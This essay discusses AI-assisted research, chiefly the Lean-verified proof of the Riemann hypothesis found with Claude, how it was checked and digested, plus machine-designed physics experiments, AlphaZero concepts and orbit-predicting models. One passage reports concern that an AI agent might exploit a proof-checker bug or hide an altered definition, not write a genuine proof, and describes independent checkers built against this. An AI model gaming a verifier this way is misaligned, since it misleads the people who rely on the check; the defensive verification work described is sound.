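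Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then", and the proof confirms them all at once. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller gave a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its correctness depended on the generalised hypothesis. Nobody has to understand the new proof to know that Miller's test is correct. However, Yates does not expect the proof to lead immediately to new technology.

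Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026, having found it with Claude, the company's AI model. His timeline of the main steps runs from 6 October to 16 November, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He published no paper, only a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code covering both the original and the generalised hypothesis. Only one of the files contained any comments, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in the argument.

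The note put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, and many people repeated the figure. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that three days later Alpöge called it a joke. Assuming that he could not produce anything readable, he had made the text as long as possible because he found big numbers funny. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages but cites no source. Neither number is a good guide to how much mathematics the argument needs.

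### What the computers checked

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.) Their checks followed four questions that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release for checking any Lean proof written by AI.

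1. *Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?* Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained identical output.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Someone could hide a changed definition in 17 million lines and so prove something easier. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
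4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step, accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages.

The extra checkers were used because kernels can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. He responded with a checker that has been formally proved never to accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. This checker was one of those that accepted Alpöge's proof. The log kept by Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also shows that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms,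 so nobody had added an extra assumption.

People still have to answer the first question, because no machine can check that the formal statements mean what mathematicians intend. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the roughly twenty lines that state the theorems. The line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, but three statements about the generalised hypothesis were new in this release. In two of them, changing "greater than zero" to "at least zero" would make the statement false, because it would include genuine zeros that lie off the critical line. A reader needs some number theory to see why the wording matters, but can read the lines in an afternoon.

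A check of Lean code also does not cover any English text that comes with it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a case from earlier in the autumn, when OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. OpenAI published a written argument and a Lean proof, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two did not correspond. Anyone who trusted the written argument because Lean had accepted the code would have been relying on an argument that no computer had checked. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written argument.

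So by 21 November the Riemann hypothesis had been verified, and it was probably one of the most thoroughly checked results in the history of mathematics, but it was not yet understood. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's comment that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### What people have learned about the argument

Mathematicians began work on this at once. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of them crowded into the main lecture theatre of the Cambridge mathematics department to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. By then mathematicians knew the general strategy but not the hardest part of the argument.

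In a note that Mowshowitz reproduces at length, Alpöge says the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov. In the 1960s Stepanov found an elementary way to prove a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, one that concerns the number of solutions of certain equations modulo a prime. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counted with repetition. If one can build such a polynomial so that every solution of the equation is a root ten times over, the equation has at most 100 solutions. Doing something similar for the ordinary whole numbers is difficult because repeated roots are defined through derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

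Alpöge and Claude replaced repeated roots with *theta lifts*, a known construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift achieves part of what one repetition does. Claude suggested chaining about √X lifts to handle a sum over the numbers up to X, an idea Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. For the numbers up to a million, that is about a thousand lifts.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map of the code by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, shows where this fits. The proof has three stages:

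- The chains of lifts, along with a great deal of other number theory, put a ceiling on certain sums over primes. Each sum measures how far the primes depart from their expected distribution. The ceiling is only slightly higher than the square root of x, and it holds throughout stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), such as 10,000 to 1,000,000, that begin as far out as one likes.
- A zero with real part greater than ½ would make the sums swing too widely to stay under the ceiling. There are therefore no such zeros.
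- A known symmetry pairs each zero to the right of the line with one to the left, so there are none on the left either.

Naskręcki describes the last two stages as well understood, and almost all the difficulty is in the ceiling. A guide by Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, shows how much remained to be done two days after the release. Working with three AI systems, he wrote 265 pages deriving the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a sum over prime powers. He then reduced the inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but he proves none of them in the guide. Lean had checked everything these hypotheses stand for, but no one had yet written it out for people.

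The code also became much shorter. Volunteers first tried deleting everything that the final theorem did not use, but Jay reports that this removed at most 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the code, and almost all the rest built tools for it, many of which Mathlib lacked. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a complete rewrite that they had produced with Claude. One edition has about 300,000 lines and a guide for readers. The other has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and Rubinstein found that six kernels accepted it.

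The shortest version has 76,000 lines, not many more than Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, but the comparison makes it look shorter than it is because it can draw on Mathlib. Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. He uses the ratio of lines to pages in the original, so his estimate depends on the 250,000 pages that Alpöge was joking about.

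Much of the original length evidently came from how Claude and Alpöge had written the proof. This seems common in AI-written proofs. Someone who needs a fact ten times can prove it once and refer back to it. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much space formal proofs save this way. AI-written proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible saving, compared with 73 per cent in Mathlib. Stating a fact once and naming it also helps readers, who can recognise it more easily when it appears again.

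By the end of November, people could therefore say roughly why the theorem holds, if they took the ceiling on trust. There was also some sign that the method could be used elsewhere. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended it to whole families of other number systems, assuming that three published theorems hold. That is closer to understanding than a bare certificate, but still far from being able to teach the proof.

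### Why people digested some results faster

Digestion is the work of turning a correct proof into one that people can follow, teach and reuse. According to Torres, on the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how far they had been digested. A proof about the Euler equations for fluids was readable, and one about the Navier–Stokes equations was readable but incomplete. The Riemann proof ranked last because it existed only in Lean.

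Two other results from 2026 were easier to understand. One disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Suppose we place n dots on a sheet of paper and count the pairs that are exactly one centimetre apart. A row of dots spaced one centimetre apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n. Erdős knew that more carefully chosen grids give slightly more pairs, but he conjectured that no arrangement gives many more. Specifically, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. AI disproved the conjecture in May 2026, so for some fixed ε above zero, there are arrangements with arbitrarily many dots that exceed this limit. A reader can understand such a disproof by learning how to build the arrangements and then counting the pairs.

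The other result is an algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The task is to connect a set of towns by cable as cheaply as possible, given the cost of laying a cable between each pair. For decades, computer scientists had wanted to know whether a method that makes no random choices could always do this in a number of steps proportional to the number of possible cables. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method on 23 November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the paper on his blog that month and quoted their statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers' own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

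The difference probably has more to do with the number of subjects involved than with length or the lack of a central idea. Anthropic's team removed more than 99 per cent of the Riemann code in five days, and the proof was still hard to follow. It also has a central idea, which Alpöge could describe in a few sentences. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador used an automated analysis to sort the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof's steps fell into 12 fields, more than those of any of the other four, and 29 per cent of the links between steps crossed from one field to another. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the sorting is rough. But if he is even approximately right, few people would know enough to follow the whole proof.

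The spanning-tree paper also had three specialists whose job was to make sense of the AI's ideas before anyone else saw them. Their work must have helped, but expert help is not always enough. The four people who simplified the four-colour proof were among the best graph theorists in the world, and their version still had 633 configurations. A proof may be long because it was written badly or because no short proof exists. The Riemann code shrank rapidly, which suggests that bad writing accounted for at least part of its length.

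Most AI-generated proofs do not have three specialists ready to check them. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, most of them produced from a single prompt. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Buzzard reported on his blog that about 45 per cent came with code that a computer could check. According to Torres, Buzzard noted in mid-November that nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of them.

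### Whether a proof that nobody understands is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that intelligibility is part of what makes something a proof. They write that proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. A mathematician can, in principle, check each step herself, but only if she can follow the argument and mathematicians can share it. A proof that people cannot understand gives them only a report that the theorem is true.

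Duede's earlier defence of opaque neural networks covered only cases where researchers justify the result in some other way, as the knot theorists did. In Alpöge's case, people cannot follow the justification itself, so the two positions are consistent.

The Lean and Mathlib communities treat the theorem as settled and look forward to work that "will help explain the new ideas". Torres quotes Aaronson, who similarly expects the proof to stand but thinks distilling its ideas will take years. People who take this view can point out that nobody has to accept the result on trust. Anyone with a 12-core computer and 24 gigabytes of memory can rebuild the short version in an hour or two, and write a new checker if they distrust the existing ones.

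Readable arguments can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released the unreadable code that established the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a readable 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. McBurnett describes how some ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the draft was not a proof.

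If a proof must be intelligible, as De Toffoli and Duede's definition requires, there is also the awkward consequence that Alpöge's code was not a proof in November 2026 but may become one, unchanged, over the next few years as people learn to read it. The status of the four-colour theorem would also be uncertain, even after fifty years in the textbooks. It seems better to say that both theorems are proved and that people understand one of the proofs only in outline.

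But they do identify something mathematicians have lost. As they acknowledge, mathematicians often rely on theorems from other fields without checking them. This worked because someone in the other field understood the proof and could answer questions about it. At first, nobody could do this for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, including the person who had released it.

### Rewarding digestion

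Tao (2026) takes a position between the two. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, he warns that an important theorem might soon have a correct proof that nobody could explain. He would call such a proof incomplete, even if a computer had checked every step. He thinks a result should not be published unless its authors could give experts a clear and correct talk about it.

Tao reasons that mathematicians want a solution to a problem and want to know that it is correct. They also want someone to explain it clearly, other mathematicians to absorb it into their work, and textbooks eventually to give the result "its right proof rather than its first proof". In the past, progress on one of these aims usually brought progress on the others, so mathematicians could reward whoever solved a problem first and expect the rest to follow. AI weakens that connection by producing proofs faster than people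 can check, explain or teach them. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digestion, which includes exposition, refereeing and the slow work of putting a result into its final form. He recommends the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines on AI in mathematics, as a starting point.

Part of his argument should also appeal to people who care only about applications. Many uses of mathematics became feasible only after people had fully understood the theory behind them. AI systems depend on that understanding too, because they learned from textbooks and papers that mathematicians had spent centuries improving.

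Tao's publication rule, applied strictly, would have held up work on this proof. Alpöge could not have given the required talk in November, so the rule would have kept him from releasing the code that Rubinstein, Naskręcki and Sernau needed to start explaining and shortening the proof. The rule makes more sense for journals than for public repositories, because a journal could wait for an explanation while everyone worked from the released code.

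AI can help digest proofs, but Tao calls its record at explaining them "decidedly mixed". It tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. Alpöge's very long written version apparently had this fault, since its first theorem began by observing that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. Tao also warns against text that is too polished. Human authors who struggle with a step usually leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. Tao learned the analyst Jean Bourgain's methods by working through papers that had frustrated him.

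The Riemann hypothesis attracted dozens of volunteers within days because it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Less famous results do not get this attention. Tao notes that a website devoted to Erdős's problems already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert has offered to check the proof, and in several cases the people who submitted it said they were not qualified to.

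## Machine-designed physics experiments and AlphaZero's chess: learning from the machine afterwards

Nobody has the job of explaining the unread proofs on the Erdős website, but two groups of researchers have taken on similar work in other fields. The physicist Mario Krenn, co-author of the oracle thought experiment, writes programs that design physics experiments and then tries to work out why the designs succeed. A team led from Google DeepMind extracted ideas from a chess program that plays better than any human and taught them to grandmasters. Both projects give some idea of how much understanding people can recover after a machine has found something, and how much effort that takes.

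### Searching for experiments

Many of Krenn's experiments use photons, the particles of light. The equipment includes mirrors, crystals that emit photons in pairs, and beam splitters, which reflect part of the light and let the rest through. The usual goal is a particular form of entanglement, in which measurements on separate photons agree in ways that ordinary causes cannot explain. Physicists can state this goal exactly, but finding an arrangement of parts that meets it takes a lot of trial and error.

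An early program called MELVIN automated the trial and error. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) describes how MELVIN arranges the available parts at random and calculates what the arrangement would produce. The calculation is possible because each part changes the light in a known way. The approach has led to about a dozen new experiments in laboratories around the world.

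The designs worked, but physicists struggled to see why. Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues explain in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (2020) that each design was a sequence of optical parts, which revealed little about the principle behind it. The random search also left the sequences far from their simplest form. Finding a useful design took tens of thousands of hours of processor time, and understanding it then took people weeks or even months. The effort could be worthwhile, since a design from 2017 contained a new way to entangle photons.

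### Drawing experiments as graphs

Krenn and Champion recount that around 2019 Krenn's group wanted to get more understanding out of its programs, but realised that it could not say what understanding was. The group then found de Regt's test, which is whether someone can foresee consequences without exact calculation. It developed an algorithm called Theseus to produce designs that people could adapt to new problems in this way.

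Theseus represents an experiment as a graph, a set of dots joined by lines. Each dot is a path that a photon can take. Each line is a source that sometimes emits a pair of photons, one into each of the paths it joins. The line's colour represents a property of the photons, such as their polarisation, and its weight represents how strongly the source contributes.

Suppose there are four paths, a, b, c and d, with a detector at the end of each. Each line between two paths represents a source that sends one photon down each of them. Blue lines, for horizontally polarised photons, join a to b and c to d. Red lines, for vertically polarised ones, join a to c and b to d. The experimenter keeps only the runs in which each detector receives one photon, so two sources must have fired and their lines must touch every path exactly once. The two blue lines do this, and so do the two red ones, but a blue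 line and a red line never do. For example, a–b and a–c send two photons to a and none to d. The four photons are therefore always all horizontal or all vertical, and because nothing records which sources fired, they are entangled in what physicists call a GHZ state.

To design an experiment, Theseus starts with every possible line and adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

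L(ω) = (1 − F(ω)) + α|ω|₁

Here ω stands for all the weights, F measures how closely the output matches the goal (1 is perfect), |ω|₁ is the sum of their sizes, and α is a small positive number. The second term shrinks the weights, so unnecessary lines become easy to spot. Once F exceeds 0.95, Theseus removes a line and adjusts the rest again. It repeats this until only a small graph is left.

One of Theseus's discoveries was a GHZ state of six photons with three colours instead of two. Theorists had shown that this kind of experiment could not produce the state perfectly, because unwanted combinations of lines always appear. Starting with 135 lines, Theseus found a solution in which three lines of each colour cover the six dots and only one unwanted combination remains, made of one line from each colour. The weight of a combination is the product of the weights of its lines. If the three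 lines in the unwanted combination each have a small weight ω and the others have weight 1, each wanted combination has weight ω, while the unwanted one has the much smaller weight ω³.

Probabilities are proportional to the squares of these weights. At ω = 0.5 the unwanted result makes up about 2 per cent of the runs the experimenter keeps, and at ω = 0.1 about one in 30,000, but 25 times fewer runs succeed. Someone who has seen the trick can extend it to more photons and more colours without running the program again, as Krenn and his colleagues did. Being able to do this satisfies de Regt's criterion.

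The graphs also made the search much faster. In a test with 81 possible target states, the older random search found 51 in 150 hours of processor time. Theseus found 51 in less than 15 minutes, which is more than 600 times as fast. People who argue for accepting less understanding in applied research assume that understanding takes extra time, but the graphs improved both speed and understanding. However, people had to invent the graphs first, and the graphs suit only certain experiments in quantum optics.

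Krenn's group still uses Theseus's approach for most of its work in that field. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) presents an open-source successor, PyTheus. *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents* (2025) describes language-model agents that turn a written idea into a task for PyTheus.

### Fifty-nine detectors and three explanations

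Krenn's next, larger project was about detecting gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time from events such as collisions between black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects them by sending laser light down two 4-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts, which alters the light when the two beams meet again.

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, too many to try one by one. The team instead simulated a grid of cells, each containing a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so a program can change the layout by adjusting numbers, such as how much light each mirror lets through.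 A grid three cells wide and three high has up to 187 adjustable numbers.

The program, Urania, ran a thousand searches at once, each improving a design step by step, and removed parts that made no difference to the result. This took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. For each target, the team tuned more than 50 settings of LIGO Voyager, a proposed next-generation detector, and then compared Urania's designs with it. A design therefore needed a better layout, not just better settings, to beat Voyager.

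| Target | Frequencies (hertz) | Largest gain in sensitivity | Better designs found | Explained in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range of sources | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times | 7 | 1 |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 2.2 times | 10 | 0 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times | 3 | 1 |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times | 39 | 1 |

The best design for detecting neutron-star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive on average, so it could detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space about 69 times as large (4.1³). In *Generative Optical Design*, an account of the published version, Adhikari's group (Caltech Experimental Gravity) puts the increase in volume at about 50 times. Both figures come from simulations.

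The paper simplifies and explains three of the 59 designs. The explanations apply beyond those three, because most of the designs the team examined share an unusual feature. Each arm has its own laser, and the beam splitter sits at the corner where the arms meet, whereas in LIGO one laser supplies both arms through a central beam splitter. If the lasers are exactly out of step, their light can be made to cancel at the output while the signals from the two arms add up.

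The supernova design also uses mirrors weighing only 10 grams. Light pushes on a mirror, and brighter light pushes it farther, which changes the distance the light travels. To test whether this mattered, the team repeated the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move. It found that the moving mirrors amplified the signal about a thousandfold but the quantum noise only slightly. Physicists already knew a simpler form of this effect as an optical spring.

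For the neutron-star design, the team accepted half the sensitivity of the original to get a layout simple enough to explain. If the loss is even across the frequencies, it reduces the volume of space the detector can cover by a factor of eight.

But studying the designs also showed that the search had ignored thermal noise, the tiny random motion in the mirrors' coatings. The simplified designs with very short cavities had far too much of it. Longer cavities allow wider beams, which average out more of this motion, so the team raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and ran the optimisation again. The broad-range design would still need better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies. Earlier, when the team had scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, the search had produced detectors that scored well but would be nearly useless, because their sensitivity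 had narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies.

Designing a detector is applied work for basic research, so the distinction between the two does not clearly settle whether physicists should build one of the 56 unexplained designs. They could learn much about its weak points without knowing why it works. The Caltech group slightly changed the settings of its designs in simulation and found that some beam splitters have to be accurate to about 0.1 per cent, while other parts tolerate errors of 10 per cent. But a simulation can only reveal problems caused by the effects it includes, and this one left out some, such as heat distorting the mirrors.

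The number of unexplained designs will probably grow. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) replaced much of the slow simulation with a neural network, which makes the search faster but doesn't make the designs easier to explain. After *Physical Review X* published the detector paper in April 2025, the journalist Micah Hanks reported that many of the tricks in the designs were still baffling, and quoted Krenn's view that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done."

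### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, so nobody had written down the chess knowledge it acquired. Its neural network rates positions and suggests moves, and the program searches through possible continuations. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many human concepts in the network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

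When AlphaZero chooses a line of play, its search also contains weaker lines that it rejected. Each position in these lines produces a pattern of activity in the network, which is a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a list of weights v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the activity t moves into the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the activity at the same point in a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If AlphaZero chose a line because it gained space on the board, for example, v might be a measure of space. When a plan's purpose is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The method favours lists in which most weights are zero, so that each one captures a single idea. The researchers called these lists concepts.

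Many of the candidates were already known to people or applied to only one position, so the team narrowed them down in three ways:

1. It used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Concepts from these positions were likely to be ones that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. It tested whether a concept could be taught. The pupil was an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept. It trained on some of these positions and then tried others, and the team checked that it improved more than it did after training on random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
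3. It tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. It kept the concepts that AlphaZero's patterns reproduced better, which eliminated another 27.1 per cent of those remaining.

Of every thousand candidates that reached the second stage, 17 or 18 survived.

The pupils were four of the world's best players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

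All four players improved. One went from 0 to 5 puzzles correct out of 12, another from 4 to 7 and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

This is an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, but treating each concept as a separate observation gives at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and note that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They ruled out a similar explanation for the AI pupil by also training it on random positions, but they gave no grandmaster a comparable lesson. Some players may also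 have learned more than their scores show, because they mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to that square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king position, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice loses. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained how the advance spoiled Black's plans. On new puzzles for this concept, the same player found two of four moves, up from none of four.

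So the grandmaster could say why a particular move worked and could sometimes find similar moves, but no one can say exactly what the concept is. The researchers describe it roughly as exploiting weaknesses to improve the placement of one's pieces, and admit that it is not obvious what the puzzles have in common. This partial understanding may be enough for a chess player, who only has to find good moves, but a scientist also has to explain a method to colleagues. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of an excerpt from a book by Grace Huckins, makes this point and adds that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

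### Krenn's dystopia, and models that people can read

According to the same summary, Krenn fears that computers will probably soon produce physics solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. He hopes that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break such solutions into manageable parts.

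Most of the detectors in Krenn's own collection are unexplained, and he published it so that other physicists could learn from it. He evidently accepts a temporary gap in understanding, provided that people are trying to close it. Whether tools can close it depends on how far a solution can be simplified. Theseus could reduce 135 lines to a few because a few were enough. If Noah Smith is right that some patterns in nature are too complicated for anyone to hold in mind, those patterns may have no version simple enough to understand.

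Another approach is to have AI build readable models from the start. The Transmitter describes the risk in neuroscience that people who could not understand the brain may end up with a model of it that they cannot understand either. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, whose research the company supports, set out a three-step programme of constraining, building and interpreting scientific models. In a mechanistic model, each part stands for something in the world. A model of a nerve cell, for example, might have one equation for each electric current through the cell's membrane. Constraining the model means narrowing its unknown quantities to values that fit the measurements. If AI writes the equations, people can read them much as an engineer reads the formula for a beam.

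A readable model can still be wrong. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, argues that many incompatible mechanisms can fit the same data almost equally well. Suppose two channels carry a cell's total current of 10 units. Their shares could be 7 and 3, or 4 and 6, and measuring the total cannot show which. Blocking the first channel would, because either 3 or 6 units would remain. McCormick considers language models especially risky because they tend to reduce a large set of possible explanations to "a single fluent narrative". Readers who see only one explanation have little reason to look for the experiment that would test it.

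### Why the Riemann proof may be harder

Krenn's group and the chess researchers had an advantage that readers of the Riemann proof may lack, because the things they explained were small. Theseus's solution for six photons has nine lines and a chess puzzle takes up part of a page, while the shortest version of the Riemann code has 76,000 lines.

They also had clear goals with numerical scores, so they could change one part and measure the effect, as the detector team did when it made the mirrors infinitely heavy. Changing one part of a proof is much less informative. Removing a necessary step leaves the theorem unproved, which shows that the step matters but not what idea it contributes.

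Both groups could also choose what to explain, whereas mathematicians digesting a proof cannot skip the steps that are hard to teach. The detector team explained three designs out of 59, and the chess researchers discarded more than 98 per cent of their candidate concepts, keeping ones that another program could learn. We can therefore infer little from their success about how often people could explain a machine's findings if they could not choose which ones to explain.

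Finally, both groups had people whose job was to explain. Anthropic's staff have done some of this for the Riemann proof too, but its size and difficulty are probably greater obstacles than a shortage of people to explain it. For the proofs on the Erdős website, the shortage of people may be the greater obstacle, since some of the proofs could be short enough for a suitable expert to explain in an afternoon, if one were willing.

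## Predicting orbits and weather without the physics

People could take apart a detector design or a chess puzzle to see why it worked, but they cannot do this with a forecast such as tomorrow's temperature. To find out whether a forecasting model has learned any of the physics, researchers have to test the model itself, preferably in situations outside its training data. They have done this with planetary orbits, where the correct law is known, and with weather, where storm warnings depend on the answer.

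### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran the orbit experiment that The Transmitter used to argue for understanding. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems of up to ten planets each, and wrote each one out as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to predict the next position. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and was trained on 20 billion tokens, the small units of data that such models process. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets stay where they are.

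The team then tested whether the model had learned anything about gravity. According to Newton, the force between a sun and a planet is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team trained the model a little further, this time to give the force on a planet, and supplied some correct answers as examples. A model that already worked with masses and distances should have needed only a few. But when the team gave it the forces at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, it got the rest badly wrong.

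On a larger set of 10,000 solar systems, the team ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits the model's answers. Five samples produced five different laws of gravity. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), which would make gravity rise and fall repeatedly as a planet moved away.

The details of these formulas probably mean little, since a search for a formula will return something odd whenever it has to fit poor answers. The comparison with a control is more informative. When a very simple method received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times. So the task was possible, and the transformer was not using the quantities it needed.

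A second experiment suggests how a model can predict so well without the physics. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of Othello, a board game, and then tuned them to reproduce the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but their version frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training had rewarded them for predicting moves, and they had kept only as much information about the board as that required.

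The team also gave a small version of the force test to three leading chatbots of 2025, whose training data certainly included Newton's law. Most of their answers were poor too. However, the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the chatbots may not have recognised the problem.

### Why the design of the model mattered

Three years earlier, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had recovered Newton's law from real data. They used 30 years of NASA's records for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their network considered every pair of bodies and computed a quantity for each pair that played the role of a force. It then added up the forces on each body and divided by a number belonging to that body:

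aᵢ = (Fᵢ₁ + Fᵢ₂ + Fᵢ₃ + …) / mᵢ, with Fᵢⱼ = −Fⱼᵢ

Here aᵢ is the acceleration of body i, Fᵢⱼ is the force on it from body j, and mᵢ acts as its mass. The network had no information about the masses or how force depends on distance, and had to learn both by fitting the recorded accelerations.

The team then isolated the part of the network that computed forces and used a program to search for a short formula that gave the same results. The program scored more than a hundred million candidates for accuracy and simplicity, and the best was Newton's law of gravity. The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network, whose predictions drifted off course after several months. When the team used the formula to estimate the masses again, the average error fell from about 9 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The formula should also work for a galaxy, whereas the network is reliable only in situations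 like those in its training data.

Lemos's network could compute accelerations only from forces between pairs of bodies, so the researchers knew where in it to look for a force law. Vafa's transformer had no part that had to represent a force, and it could have reached the right positions through many different internal procedures. But Lemos and colleagues had built in a good deal of physics, including Newton's second law (the division by mᵢ) and his third (the rule that forces come in equal and opposite pairs). Researchers in a field where such laws haven't been discovered wouldn't know what to build in.

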